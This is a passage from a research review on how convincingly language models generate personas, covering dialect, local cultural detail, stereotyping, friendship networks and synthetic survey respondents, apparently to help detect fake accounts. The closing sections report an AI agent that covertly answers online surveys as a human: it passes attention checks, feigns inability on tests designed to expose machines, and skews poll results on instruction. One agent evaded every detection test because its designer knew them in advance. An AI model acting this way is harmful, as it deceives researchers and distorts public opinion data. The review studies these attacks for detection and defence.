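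Al Kautsar, Almheiri and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural Benchmarking of LLMs in Standard and Dialectal Arabic Dialogues*, tested GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on the dialects of 13 countries. They scored translations from 0 (standard Arabic) to 1 (far from standard Arabic). GPT-5's translations averaged 0.61, the same as the human translations, and Gemini's averaged 0.67, so both models used about the right amount of dialect. But when the models were asked to continue a conversation in a particular country's dialect, an automatic identifier recognised that dialect in only 45% of GPT-5's replies and 51% of Gemini's.

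The identifier is unreliable. It recognised standard Arabic in only 72% to 76% of the replies that the same two models were supposed to write in it, which should be the easier task. The other measure of quality came from GPT-5, which rated its own replies highest. If the identifier is even roughly right, though, the models' remaining weakness is keeping to the right country's dialect. A persona from Casablanca who slips into another country's colloquial Arabic would score well on dialect in general but still puzzle a Moroccan.

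### What further training achieves

Anya, the invented pensioner from Leeds, would need the English of northern England. In *DiaLLM*, Painter, Srirag and colleagues (2026) tried to teach small models this variety, along with Indian and Australian English. They continued pretraining Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Gemma 3 4B, each on about 20 million tokens (words or pieces of words) from 18 national and regional varieties. They then fine-tuned the models on answers that a rule-based program had converted into the target dialect, and afterwards tried three kinds of preference tuning.

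Two people familiar with each variety compared Llama's answers before and after the dialect training. Excluding ties, they judged the fine-tuned version more dialectal in 87% of comparisons for Northern British English and 84% for Indian English. For Australian English the figure was 48%, effectively no preference, and the two judges agreed little more than chance would predict.

The gains are clear, but the ordinary model was easy to beat because questions about matters such as good advice or people who are always late gave it no reason to answer in dialect. The judges also chose which answer was more dialectal and did not assess whether a person might have written it. One fine-tuned Qwen answer spoke of decisions that "align with me core values". Using "me" for "my" is correct in northern dialect, but the rest sounds like a corporate website, so people in Leeds would not believe that a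 retired school cook had written it.

*DiaLLM* also contains the most direct evidence that counting and asking measure different things. Two of its preference-tuning methods reward the model for dialect features, which a second program detects. The dialect part of the reward is

φ = log(1 + Σ pᵢ)

where pᵢ is that program's estimate of the probability that feature i is present, and the sum runs over the features of the target variety. This part has a weight of 0.8, and two measures of whether the meaning has survived have 0.1 each. The method called GRPO reached the highest feature scores for all three models. Yet when the human judges saw answers from all three tuning methods side by side, they chose GRPO's as the most dialectal least often, whichever the variety.

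The formula suggests one way this could happen. Northern British English has 30 features on the list. Three features that are certain to be present add 3 to the score, but so do 30 features rated 10% likely. A model can therefore raise its score through many faint resemblances without writing anything a reader would recognise as dialect. In a separate linguistic analysis, Painter and colleagues found that Llama and Qwen produced the fewest visible dialect markers when trained with GRPO. For Indian and Northern British English, the judges preferred a simpler method that learned from pairs of answers in which the dialect version was marked as better.

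The list of features may also be partly at fault. It comes from eWAVE, a reference atlas of English grammar around the world. For *DialectLLM*, Oh, Vicinanza and colleagues (2026) asked native linguists and other speakers how common the atlas's features are in their own national varieties today. Their ratings matched the atlas for only 34% of the features. An earlier system built on the atlas had given an Irish speaker the word "thou", which the Irish annotators called archaic.

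The annotators also said that AI assistants should avoid up to 90% of the features, depending on the variety. Their advice was about chatbots answering customers, not how personas should speak, but it gives developers of assistants a reason to leave out much dialect grammar, even if they learn to produce it well.

Oh and colleagues gave models the corrected features to transform text into eight varieties besides standard American. The models handled vocabulary and spelling reliably when given explicit rules, but kept reverting to standard grammar unless given the grammatical rules one at a time. Without rules, they also made vocabulary and spelling mistakes of the kind a word list fixes. They used the British "aubergine" for Australians, who say "eggplant", and "organise" for Canadians, who generally prefer "organize".

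Oh and colleagues then tested 17 models, including Claude Opus 4.1, on choosing the reply that suited the user's variety. The best model scored about 70%. Fine-tuning raised the small Qwen3 8B from about 30% to 90% on single-turn conversations, well above the larger models. But choosing a reply is much easier than writing one, and the training and test conversations came from the same process. When the task was to identify the variety of real text from a separate corpus, fine-tuning raised the model's score from 39% to 58%.

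These studies have gaps in coverage. *DialectLLM* includes Nigerian English but not Nigerian Pidgin, and *DiaLLM* used text from Singapore in pretraining but didn't test whether its models could write like a Singaporean. The strongest models tested, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, all date from 2025. The invented Bavarian and the heavy respellings come from even older and smaller models, so they are a poor guide to what an operator could produce at the end of 2026.

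### Speakers change with their audience

Every test described here needs a baseline of how real people speak, but people's speech varies. Speakers of African American English, for example, may shift towards standard forms when the interviewer is a stranger or is not Black. De Timmerman and colleagues therefore used only the 48 CORAAL interviews in which a Black interviewer already knew the speaker well, while Dunlap and McCoy used all 272. Their baselines may differ because of this choice alone.

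Writing varies in the same way. Sandoval and colleagues separately asked 104 Black Americans which kind of English a model should use in various situations, including when it finishes their own messages. Respondents preferred mainstream English for emails and were more open to dialect in texts to friends. Raters in the main study agreed slightly, on average, that mainstream English from public radio interviews sounded like something a Black American would say.

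A lack of dialect is therefore very weak evidence that a persona is fake. A real Leeds pensioner who writes to strangers about bus fares might well use the standard English she learned at school. Dialect from the wrong place is more suspicious, but she may have married a Scot or spent thirty years in Bristol. It would be stranger if she used "summat" and "nowt" just as often with the council's transport department as with her sister. A moderator would have to see both sets of messages to notice that, and most fake accounts have no messages to family.

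## Local knowledge and social detail in generated personas

Even if a model writes convincing dialect, it also has to invent the everyday details that people mention online, such as what they cooked, where they worship, whom they saw and what the council has just closed. In *TALES*, Bhagat, Bhatt and colleagues (2025) asked people in India to mark whatever seemed wrong in generated stories about places they knew. The readers' objections include examples of four kinds of failure.

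| Failure | Example | Objection | Who could notice it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| False fact | A grandfather in Manipur remembers a hero's statue at the Polo Ground | The statue stands at a war memorial in Khongjom | Anyone who looks it up |
| Outdated fact | Kathmandu's economy thrives on barter | The story might as well be set in the Middle Ages | Here, most outsiders; for small recent changes, only locals |
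| True but stereotyped detail | The smell of filter coffee wakes a man in South India | Many people there prefer tea | Mostly locals, because outsiders expect the coffee |
| True details that rarely occur together | A meal in Amritsar includes both kidney beans with rice and mustard greens with flatbread | Both are typical local dishes, but people don't usually eat them at the same meal | Mostly locals |

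A reader who checks a persona's claims can miss an outdated fact if they find an old page. Sheikh Hasina was prime minister of Bangladesh until August 2024, and a model whose training data ended before then would still have a persona from Dhaka call her the prime minister unless it searched the web.

Unlikely combinations are usually hard for outsiders to spot because each part is true on its own. One exception is a story set in Kerala that had a temple priest called Father Thomas. Kerala has many temples and many Christians, but a reader needs little local knowledge to see that "Father Thomas" would be a Christian priest.

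Locals can also reject details that outsiders would defend. One participant objected to a camel ride into the desert outside Jodhpur, saying there was no desert there, although guidebooks call the city the gateway to the Thar desert.

### What locals notice and others miss

In the main part of the study, six models wrote 540 stories of about 1,000 words, and 108 people from 71 Indian cities, towns and villages checked stories set in their own areas. They found errors in 88% of the stories, with an average of 5.4 per story, including mistakes of language and logic. Stories set in places with fewer than 100,000 inhabitants had about one more error than those set in cities of over a million. A small home town therefore gives a model more chances to make mistakes, but fewer readers know the place well enough to notice them.

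A model can also avoid errors by being vague. Llama 3.3 70B made the fewest errors per story (3.5), but it also mentioned the fewest culturally specific details, 46 per story compared with 87 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini got a smaller share of its details wrong (4.5% against 8.6%), and readers found its stories easier to relate to. A profile that mentions "lunch" without naming the dish can't name an implausible one, so a profile without errors may just contain few specific details.

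These counts do not show how well errors distinguish generated writing from human writing, because the readers were looking for mistakes and read no stories written by people. An Indian novelist writing about someone else's village would presumably have made mistakes too.

*JuICE* (2026) compares the errors that local people and language models detect in generated text. Its 44 annotators, from the United States, South Korea, Indonesia and Bangladesh, checked 1,050 generated stories, ideas and pieces of advice. The researchers separate errors that anyone can verify from "thick" errors, which depend on local expectations and associations. In one thick error, a character in Bangladesh sits in a coffee shop where a local would expect a roadside tea stall. In another, a story set in Indonesia describes a city as smelling pleasantly of jasmine, which Indonesians associate with funerals and ceremonies.

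Thick errors made up 46.5% of the errors that people found, but only 24% of those that GPT-5.1 found. None of the ten models tested as judges caught more than 48% of the errors that people had found. Foreign moderators may perform differently from language models, but these models have read far more about Indonesia than most moderators have, and they still missed many of the errors. Thick errors also appear in texts about well-documented countries. They made up about 70% of the errors that Americans found in texts about the United States, perhaps because those texts contained few language mistakes to distract them.

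### What models know and what they use

Newer models answer questions about particular cultures much more accurately. On *PUMA* (2026), a test of Polish culture that uses images and documents, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 61.7 and Claude Fable 5 scored 78.0. On *MSQA* (2026), whose questions come from native sources in several languages, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest, at 68.7, and GPT-5.5 scored 55.6. Most models scored higher on beliefs and values than on history, symbols and social norms.

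Web search does not always help. It lowered GPT-5.5's accuracy on *CulturalRiddles* (2026) by 11.8 percentage points, possibly because search favours familiar associations. The answer to one Kenyan riddle was the home of the "Lunatic Express", a nickname for the Uganda Railway, but several models named the railway itself.

Knowledge of a single district is weaker than knowledge of a country, at least in the models of 2025. Gao, Xu and Thebault-Spieker (2025), in *LocalBench*, wrote 14,782 questions about 526 American counties, using census data, local news and local forums on Reddit. The best score on questions without numerical answers was 56.8%, from Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search. Search had raised that model's score from 52.5%, but it lowered GPT-4.1's from 47.0% to 35.6%. (The paper's summary credits search with a gain of 13.6 points for Gemini, which matches a comparison with the smaller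 Gemini 2.5 Flash.)

No model scored above 15.5% on numerical questions. That result matters less for personas, because the questions covered things like median household income and an answer had to fall within 2% of the true value, which few residents could manage. A pensioner who quoted her county's median income to the dollar would be more suspicious than one who didn't know it.

Missing knowledge does not explain most of the errors in the Indian stories. Bhagat and colleagues turned the errors into 1,683 questions and put them to the same six models, which answered 77% of the English ones correctly. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly answered 78% of the English questions based on its own mistakes. These figures probably overstate what a model can recall while writing, since a question draws attention to the problem. For example, one question is which of three dishes from the state of Odisha people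 do not usually serve at a wedding, but a model describing a wedding feast gets no such hint. Still, a model that can answer these questions could correct many of its own errors if someone asked it to check.

Social norms are harder to look up than physical details such as statues. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) compared models' judgements with those of people in many societies. For GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the average correlation within a society was between 0.86 and 0.91 in the region each model judged best, and between 0.76 and 0.79 in the region it judged worst. Even the lowest of these correlations is high, but the models underestimated how much societies differ, so a persona from an unfamiliar country may behave a little too much like people from elsewhere.

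### Faith and party in Bangladesh

If the prompt doesn't specify religion, the generated personas may leave out some faiths entirely. Amidei and colleagues had models build populations of personas from personality questionnaires. None of the personas was Muslim or Jewish, and most were agnostic or outside the major faiths, though the Llama models leaned towards Christianity.

In *Misalignment of LLM-Generated Personas with Human Perceptions in Low-Resource Settings*, Prama, Danforth and Dodds (2025) instead specified each persona's identity. Their eight Bangladeshi personas were a man, a woman, a Muslim, a Hindu, a Christian, a Buddhist, and a supporter of each of the two main parties, the Awami League and the Bangladesh Nationalist Party (BNP). A sociologist wrote 100 questions on politics, religion and gender, covering events from the 1971 war of independence to the 2024 uprising and the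 interim government that followed. Seven models answered as the personas, and people who identified with each group answered the same questions. Three Bangladeshi annotators then judged every answer good or bad.

They accepted about 87% of the human answers. Among the models, GPT-5 scored highest at 61.7% and Jamba 1.5 Large scored lowest at 37.3%. Religion was the hardest subject for the models, and Buddhist personas generally did worst.

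Participants also rated the personas from 1 to 7. For credibility, or how much the persona seemed like a real person, people averaged 6.21, GPT-5 came closest with 5.48, and Grok 3 scored 4.90. For empathy, or how well the raters felt they understood the persona, people averaged 5.46 and Grok 4.51. People therefore scored 1.31 points higher than Grok for credibility and 0.95 higher for empathy, and each gap was about as large as the typical spread of individual ratings. Grok's averages were still above the midpoint of 4, so raters on the whole leaned towards finding its personas believable.

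The percentages do not measure factual accuracy. One question was who deserves credit for declaring independence in 1971. The Awami League supporter said that Sheikh Mujibur Rahman had declared it and that an army officer, Ziaur Rahman, had merely read out a declaration on his behalf. The BNP supporter called that account a deliberate distortion and credited Ziaur Rahman. The annotators accepted both of these contradictory answers.

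The annotators rejected both of GPT-5's answers. Its BNP supporter called Mujib an important figure and said the war had been a collective effort of millions, which few partisans would find satisfying. But its Awami League supporter made nearly the same points as the human supporter, leaving out only the accusation that the BNP had distorted history. If the annotators rejected it for that omission, they were partly judging how partisan an answer sounded.

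Across the whole set, the models' answers were happier in tone than the human answers, averaging 5.99 versus 5.60 on a word-happiness scale from 1 to 9. The models wrote "harmony" and "freedom" more often, and "corruption" and "violence" less often. An outsider might take a mild party supporter for a reasonable person, but someone who has lived through a Bangladeshi election would probably wonder why the supporter wasn't angrier.

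The comparison includes few human answers. The total of 2,080 answers allows only one human answer per question for each persona, so a handful of people may represent an entire party or faith. The prompts also gave the model only an identity and a country, with no home town, job or family.

### How a flattering portrait can be a stereotype

Personas of Americans from ethnic minorities often have too much of their group's character, unlike GPT-5's BNP supporter, which had too little. Narayanan Venkit, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Tale of Two Identities*, asked 126 people in the United States about themselves, including their average day and their values. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek v2.5 then answered the same questions in the role of 1,512 matching personas. Some prompts gave only the person's race, while the fullest also gave age, sex, job, nationality and relationship status.

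To find overused words, the researchers compared each minority's personas with the white ones. They gave every word a score:

z = [log(a₁ / (N₁ + P − a₁)) − log(a₂ / (N₂ + P − a₂))] / √(1/a₁ + 1/a₂)

Here a₁ is the word's count in the minority group's text plus its count in the whole collection, and a₂ is the same sum for the white personas. N₁ and N₂ are the two groups' total word counts, and P is the total word count of the collection. Adding the collection's counts keeps a rare word from seeming distinctive after one or two uses. Suppose "heritage" occurs 40 times in 10,000 words by Hispanic personas and 10 times in 10,000 words by white ones, and these texts are the whole collection. Then a₁ is 90, a₂ is 60 and z is about 2.4, which is above 1.96, the threshold for a distinctive word.

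The distinctive words for Black personas included "Atlanta", "resilience", "justice" and "jazz". Native American personas had "ancestor", "elders" and "wisdom", and Hispanic ones had "abuela" (grandmother), "salsa" and "roots". White personas had milder markers, such as "hiking" and "Midwest". Real people's distinctive words were mostly more ordinary, though some were also stereotypical, such as "math" and "anime" for Asian participants.

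The study's preprint, *A Tale of Two Identities* (2025), prints GPT-4o's answers beside one from a real Black woman in her early fifties who manages engineering projects. Given only her race, the model described a teacher raised on gospel music and tough love, who speaks up about social justice and loves natural hair care. Penn State's *Chatbots overemphasize sociodemographic stereotypes, researchers report* says that a real person might mention one or two such topics but generally not all of them. The model's answer is therefore unlikely as well as stereotyped.

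With the full profile, the gospel music and hair care disappeared. The persona was now an engineer, but she talked about resilience and about often being the only woman and person of colour in the room. The real woman's answer gave no indication of her race. She wrote that she was a single parent of five, volunteered as a patient advocate and spent too much time in doctors' offices because of a weak immune system.

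None of the generated answers is insulting. On an automatic sentiment scale from −1 to 1, answers averaged 0.81 for Hispanic personas and 0.48 for Hispanic people. The averages for white personas and people were 0.77 and 0.59, so the models' answers were more positive than real people's for everyone, but especially for minorities. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues call this benevolent bias. Praise can be a stereotype because the model applies it to the whole group without any information about the individual. Calling someone "resilient" also implies a hardship that the person may never have had. A filter for hostile language would miss this kind of stereotype, and an outsider may well mistake it for respect.

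The flattery also makes the personas alike. The researchers measured how much the answers within each group differed in meaning. With race alone in the prompt, Hispanic personas scored 1.19 and Hispanic people 1.97, while white personas scored 1.68 and white people 1.92. The paper's formula cannot produce values much above 1 for groups of this size, so the researchers must have rescaled the scores. Only the comparison is informative, and it suggests that a list of generated Hispanic residents would look repetitive sooner than a list of generated white residents.

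*The Impostor is Among Us* (2025) compared ten generated personas with ten written by novices. Readers found the generated ones clearer and more informative, but also more positive and more stereotypical. Clarity may be a weak sign that a persona is invented, since real people rarely describe themselves as complete and consistent characters.

### Friends

A persona's friends can be implausible even when every detail of its own life is right. In *When Do LLMs Generate Realistic Social Networks?*, Kilaru, Manikyala and colleagues (2026) had three sizes of GPT-4.1 choose friendships among the same 50 personas, producing 192 networks. In some networks, the model chose friends for one persona at a time, while in others it saw the whole list and assigned every friendship at once. They measured how strongly personas favored their own group by dividing the share of friendships within a group by the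 share expected from chance.

The list had 26 Republicans and 24 Democrats, so about 49% of random friendships would link members of the same party. Across four prompt languages, the ratio for politics stayed between 1.57 and 1.79, meaning 77% to 88% of friendships were within a party. *LLMs generate structurally realistic social networks but overestimate political homophily* (2024), whose method the study adapts, had found that models exaggerate political sorting compared with real networks.

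The ratio for religion depended much more on the language of the prompt. It reached 1.74 when the model assigned all the friendships at once from a prompt in Hindi, though the personas were the same Americans. Japanese prompts made age more important. Kilaru and colleagues suggest that religion is more prominent in Hindi text and age in Japanese text, which is plausible, but they did not examine the training data.

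Cultural framing in English prompts mainly changed how well connected the network was. When the model chose friends for one persona at a time, about 92% of the personas in the Indian setting formed a single connected group, the highest share of the four countries. These personas were still Republicans and Democrats, so the results show how a model reacts to the word "India" rather than how Indians make friends.

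Model size mattered too. GPT-4.1 and its mini version disagreed on 9% to 10% of all possible friendships, and the smallest version, nano, differed from each of them on 19% to 24%. Even 10% is a lot, because only about 6% of the possible friendships existed when the model assigned them all at once.

The networks were also too close-knit. The clustering coefficient, which measures how often a person's friends are also friends with each other, was 0.61 in networks from GPT-4.1 mini and 0.45 in real ones.

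A generated social network can have realistic overall statistics even when individuals in it have the wrong mix of friends. In *Validating LLM-generated political networks with survey-reported partisan exposure*, Tonin, Tizzoni and colleagues (2026) based 100 personas on real Americans who had reported in a survey how many of their friends and relatives were Democrats or Republicans. Five open models from 2023 and 2024 then chose friends for the personas. Llama 3.1 70B gave personas too many friends from their own party and too few from the other, by more than a point on the survey's five-point scale. Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B gave nearly all personas, including Republicans, too few Republican friends.

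Part of this gap may arise because the survey asked about friends or family, while the models only chose friends from 100 strangers, and people do not choose their relatives. A persona's contacts could look wrong for the same reason, with many like-minded friends but no brother-in-law who votes differently. A moderator in another country could notice this without local knowledge, but would need to see the full contact list and have some idea of how each contact votes.

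## Synthetic survey respondents: missing variation and undetected individuals

Survey researchers can measure how a generated population differs from a real one because real people have already answered the same questions. A moderator who suspects that 300 accounts from Leeds are AI-generated can't make this comparison without knowing what 300 real residents would have written. The survey studies cover both the open and the covert use of synthetic respondents.

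### From a profile to a set of answers

A researcher simulates a respondent by describing a person in the prompt, such as a 61-year-old woman in Leeds who left school at 16 and votes Labour, and asking the model to answer as her. Repeating this for thousands of profiles, often taken from a real survey, produces a silicon sample. Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, point out that most studies ask each question separately, so only the profile connects one answer with the next. In their own tests, they also included up to three of the respondent's earlier answers in the prompt.

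A simulation can be right in one respect and wrong in another. Suppose ten Leeds residents rate their support for a fare rise on a scale of 1 to 5, and a model does the same for ten matching profiles.

| | Real residents | Simulated residents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Five bus users | 1, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 |
| Five drivers | 2, 3, 4, 5, 5 | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 |
| Average of all ten | 3.0 | 3.0 |
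| Group averages | 2.2 and 3.8 | 2.0 and 4.0 |
| Variance of all ten | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Variance explained by group | 32% | 100% |

A newspaper that printed only the overall average would not notice the problem. The variance (the average squared distance from the mean) is half as large in the simulation, so the variance ratio is 0.5 instead of 1. The subgroup error is only 0.2 points for each group, but it widens the gap between bus users and drivers from 1.6 points to 2. The largest difference is in the last row. How people travel explains only a third of the variation in real opinions, because real bus users disagree with one another, but it explains all of the variation in the simulation.

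Researchers also check whether answers to different questions correlate as they do among real people. If all the simulated bus users want a new bus lane and all the drivers oppose it, support for the lane and support for the fare rise have a correlation of −1, the strongest negative value possible. Among real residents the correlation would be much weaker, since some drivers would like a bus lane and some bus users wouldn't care.

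### The case for simulation

In the best-known early test, *Out of One, Many* (2022; journal version 2023), Argyle and colleagues gave GPT-3 the backgrounds of real participants in the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026) reports correlations of 0.90 to 0.94 between GPT-3's answers and the human ones. The test was fairly easy, because the profiles included party and ideology, which predict most Americans' votes. In another part of the 2022 study, judges read short lists of words describing Democrats and Republicans. They attributed 61.7% of the human lists and 61.2% of GPT-3's to a person, so even in 2022 a single generated answer could pass as human.

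One of the strongest later results comes from market research. *Answering the persona, not the person* (Suchecki and Florès, 2026) describes work by Maier and colleagues with the toothpaste maker Colgate-Palmolive. A language model wrote a free-text opinion of a product, and software converted the text into a rating by comparing it with reference statements. Across 57 surveys with 9,300 human responses, the method ranked products by purchase intent with about 90% of the reliability that people achieve when asked twice. The ratings also had a realistic distribution, which suggests that asking a model directly for a number causes some of the missing variation.

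The most detailed profiles come from *Generative Agent Simulations of 1000 People* (2024), by Park and colleagues, who based each synthetic respondent on a two-hour interview with a real person. According to *Conditional Endorsement* (2026), the 1,052 synthetic respondents matched the real people's answers to a major American survey 85% as accurately as those people matched their own answers two weeks later. For example, if people repeated 80% of their answers, the synthetic respondents would have matched 68%.

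Even an impressive rate of matches doesn't guarantee realistic variation, because a simulation that always gives the most common answer will usually be right when most people agree. Kumagae and Kaneko note that Park and colleagues warned that their own simulations could predict individual answers well and still misrepresent how attitudes correlate across the sample. The result also has limited implications for fake accounts, because each simulation drew on an interview about a real person's life, while a fake persona has only the details that its operator or the model invents.

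Simulation may work better for experiments than for opinion polls. *ExploraTwin, a Non-Profit Research Platform for Digital Twin Simulations* (2026) cites a 2026 *Nature* article by Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues. According to the article's title, language models can predict the results of social science experiments. Such a result is usually a difference between two group averages, which a model can predict correctly without reproducing the disagreement within either group.

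### Where the variation goes missing

When Wang and colleagues sorted free-text answers into five categories, 100 answers from GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 to the same question typically fell into only three. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's choice of words more random, did not solve the problem. At the highest setting tested, GPT-4's text became incoherent, yet its answers were still less varied than people's by three of the four measures. However, people categorised their own answers while GPT-3.5 categorised the models', which could have made the models' answers look less varied.

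Bisbee and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2024. As Suchecki and Florès summarise it, the synthetic answers varied too little and changed with the wording and timing of the prompt.

These studies used old models, but Suchecki and Florès found a related problem in Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini, two cheaper models from 2025. They took 500 people from each of 28 countries in the European Social Survey and gave the models each person's characteristics, including country and personal values. The models then answered 15 attitude questions that the person had also answered. These characteristics explained 19% of the variation in the real answers, 70% in Gemini's and 73% in GPT-5-mini's.

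The total spread of the answers was less abnormal. The profile explained variation equal to 62% of the human variance for Gemini and 47% for GPT-5-mini. Dividing these figures by the previous ones, which were shares of each model's own variance, gives ratios of model to human variance of roughly 0.89 and 0.64. Gemini's answers were therefore spread almost as widely as people's, and checking only the variance ratio would have revealed little wrong. But most of that spread was between profiles, and the variation that the profile left unexplained was about a third as large for Gemini as for people.

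The synthetic respondents resembled a typical person with the same profile more than the individual they were based on. Their answers correlated with that individual's at only 0.28 (Gemini) and 0.26 (GPT-5-mini). They correlated with the estimated average answer for people of that profile at 0.59 and 0.55, while the real individuals' answers correlated with that average at only 0.44. Asking the model again added little variation, only 12% of the human variation that the profile left unexplained.

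The synthetic respondents' answers to different questions were also too closely related. Suchecki and Florès measured this with the participation ratio, which estimates how many independent patterns underlie a set of answers. It was 9.7 for people and just over 5 for each model, so one synthetic answer predicts the others better than a real one does. The models relied heavily on a few details, often the one closest in meaning to the question. When the researchers withheld the most influential detail, the second most influential became the most influential for 13 of the 15 questions.

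A population can even match people on every question and still consist of respondents unlike any real ones. To measure this, Kumagae and Kaneko treat each respondent's 100 answers as a point and calculate a respondent coverage gap:

RCG = d(real to generated) / d(real to real)

The first distance is measured from each real respondent to the most similar generated one, and the second to the most similar other real respondent. Each d is the distance within which 95% of the real respondents have their nearest match. A ratio of 1 means the generated sample is as good as a second sample of real people, while a higher ratio means some real people have no close counterpart in the generated sample.

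| Source of the answers | World Values Survey, US part | American National Election Studies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Six language models | 1.20–1.28 | 1.28–1.37 |
| Each answer drawn separately from the real distribution | 1.16 | 1.25 |
| Statistical model that also reproduces links between pairs of questions | 1.04 | 1.09 |

All six models did worse than a statistical method that draws each answer separately, without regard to whether the answers make sense together. The models were at a disadvantage because the statistical methods had access to the real answers, and the models ran with little or no reasoning. Stronger models, such as GPT-5.4, could match or come close to the separate draws, and sometimes beat them, as could some models that reasoned more or were given all the earlier answers, but none beat the method that also reproduced links between questions.

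The six models failed in different ways. Llama 3.3 70B's respondents clustered around typical people. On the election survey, GPT-5.4-nano also produced some combinations of answers unusually far from any real respondent's.

For most of the world, the evidence concerns how well models reproduce differences between countries. Suchecki and Florès describe a test by Chen and colleagues that used data from 67,201 people in 74 countries who took the Global Preference Survey, which covers traits such as patience and willingness to take risks. The models reproduced most of the differences between demographic groups but only about half of the cultural dimensions, and their match with individuals was consistent but modest. Synthetic respondents from an unfamiliar country may therefore vary correctly by age and sex but still misrepresent the country's culture.

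A model can simulate national averages accurately and still simulate individuals poorly. In C. Wang's study of European data, summarised by Suchecki and Florès, adding the country's name to the prompt raised the typical correlation between real and simulated national averages from −0.03 to 0.52. The match with individuals remained negligible, and was no better where the averages were more accurate. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) tested GPT-5.4 on a national population that researchers had seldom simulated, and the model's samples still differed meaningfully from the human ones.

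### When the model also writes the profile

In most of these studies, the profiles belonged to real people. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, tested what happens when a model invents part of the profile, as it might for a fake account. They used six open models to generate about a million personas at four levels of detail. The simplest profiles contained only characteristics drawn from US census data, such as age, sex, race and state. At the second level, a model added facts like income and occupation, chosen from fixed categories. At the third, it added subjective details, including political affiliation and leisure interests, and at the fourth it wrote a free-form description.

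The researchers then had the personas vote in the 2024 US presidential election. When Llama 3.1 70B was used both to write the profiles and to simulate the votes, the simplest profiles came closest to the real result. As the model added more detail to make the personas lifelike, the vote moved further towards the Democrats, until they won every state. The same shift appeared for the 2016 and 2020 elections, although the models' training data presumably included those results.

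Part of the shift may come from the model inventing too many Democrats when it fills in political affiliation. But opinions on other subjects changed too. Personas with more generated detail were more likely to choose an environmentally friendly car over a cheaper one, and *La La Land* over *Transformers*. Li and colleagues had no human answers to those two questions, so these results show that the model's output changed, but not whether it became less accurate. The direction of the shift also depends on the model, since Yi-34B, a Chinese model, leaned strongly to the right.

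The descriptions became more cheerful as they grew longer. Words like "proud", "family" and "community" were common, while hardship was largely missing. Li and colleagues suggest that this optimism contributes to the skewed opinions, but they did not test this, for example by adding misfortunes to the same personas. Correct ages and postcodes would therefore not be enough for the 300 residents of Leeds if a model wrote the rest of their descriptions.

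### A model that passes as a respondent

The problem is different when a model covertly answers a real survey. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) used OpenAI's o4-mini to build an AI agent, a program that can operate a web page by itself, and tested it on the checks that survey organisers use. For each run, the agent received a new persona, whose age, sex, race, education, income, state and party Westwood drew at random with weights based on census estimates. The agent kept a record of its answers so that later ones would be consistent with them. Westwood aimed to make each completed survey look reasonable to a researcher, not to match the population's distribution of answers.

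The agent took 20 standard attention checks 300 times each and made ten errors in 6,000 trials, a pass rate of 99.8%. It never claimed to have visited the moon or to live in a town that doesn't exist. Westwood also gave it tasks that are easy for a model and hard for most people, such as reciting the US Constitution or writing code in Fortran, an old programming language. He calls these reverse shibboleths. The agent declined 97.7% of them, behaving like someone who couldn't do them.

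The personas also had gaps in their knowledge that suited their level of education. Those with a postgraduate degree named 95.5% of state capitals correctly, compared with 30% for those who hadn't finished high school. Westwood acknowledges that the overall score of 74.8% was still unrealistically high.

His results also suggest an oddly uniform population. None of the personas under 30 owned a home, though some young Americans do. On a 1-to-7 scale measuring desire for social chaos, the average was 1.14 and the answers hardly varied. When asked to name America's main military rival, 86% said China and the rest said Russia. A 28-year-old tenant who dislikes chaos and worries about China is believable, but it is implausible that 300 such people would include no exceptions.

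Westwood then instructed the agents to favour one party. This moved the Republican share in a hypothetical 2028 election from 38% to 97% or 1%, depending on the party, while the personas' stated party membership stayed about the same. In seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 campaign, which averaged about 1,600 respondents each, between 10 and 52 biased respondents would have been enough to change which candidate was ahead. This calculation assumes that the agents are already in the panel and have been selected for the survey.

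### Replies and countermeasures

That assumption drew the main criticism. *Reply to Westwood* (Rothschild, Barari and colleagues, 2026) argues that completing one survey is much easier than remaining in a managed panel, where companies track a member's device, behaviour and answers over many surveys. It also objects that nobody can reproduce the result because Westwood withheld his code. One of the reply's authors works for Prolific, a large panel company, and another used to advise it. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, which had published Westwood's study, rejected the reply, and its authors posted it themselves.

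Prolific also funded a survey of the problem, described in Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* Fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies contained text that a person probably hadn't written. Amazon's Mechanical Turk was the exception, at about 16% of 400 responses. Westwood objected that Prolific had a financial interest and that outsiders couldn't examine its detection tool.

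Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, provide better evidence because they disclose their tests and gave them to 211 people in person. Five of their 12 tests separated people from agents well. The most effective examined typing rhythm and pasting. Others gave instructions in transparent text that only software would read, or set multi-part reverse shibboleths. Among the people tested in person, 2.4% failed at least one of the five tests. On the seven online platforms, the proportion ranged from 6% at Prolific to 41% at Mechanical Turk.

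These percentages are not exact shares of AI agents, since people at home may look up an answer or paste in text. *From authenticity ecosystems to human–AI hybrid societies* (Tchernichovski and Jacoby, 2026), a commentary on the study, treats the results as confirmation of significant AI use on every platform. That conclusion is too strong for Prolific, where the failure rate did not differ significantly from the rate among people tested in person.

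Zhang and colleagues caught every commercial agent that had only general instructions, and every agent from six independent designers who had not seen the survey. They also caught autonomous agents that used an extended version of Westwood's prompt. But they never detected an agent built by one designer who knew the tests and could practise on them. It took 22.5 minutes on average, compared with 8.2 for a person, and cost $6.23 to run when the survey paid $1. Tchernichovski and Jacoby are not convinced that this expense protects surveys, because AI agents are quickly becoming cheaper. They recommend physical checks such as video or eye tracking, but warn that these would drive away undocumented workers, political minorities and others with reasons to avoid registration.

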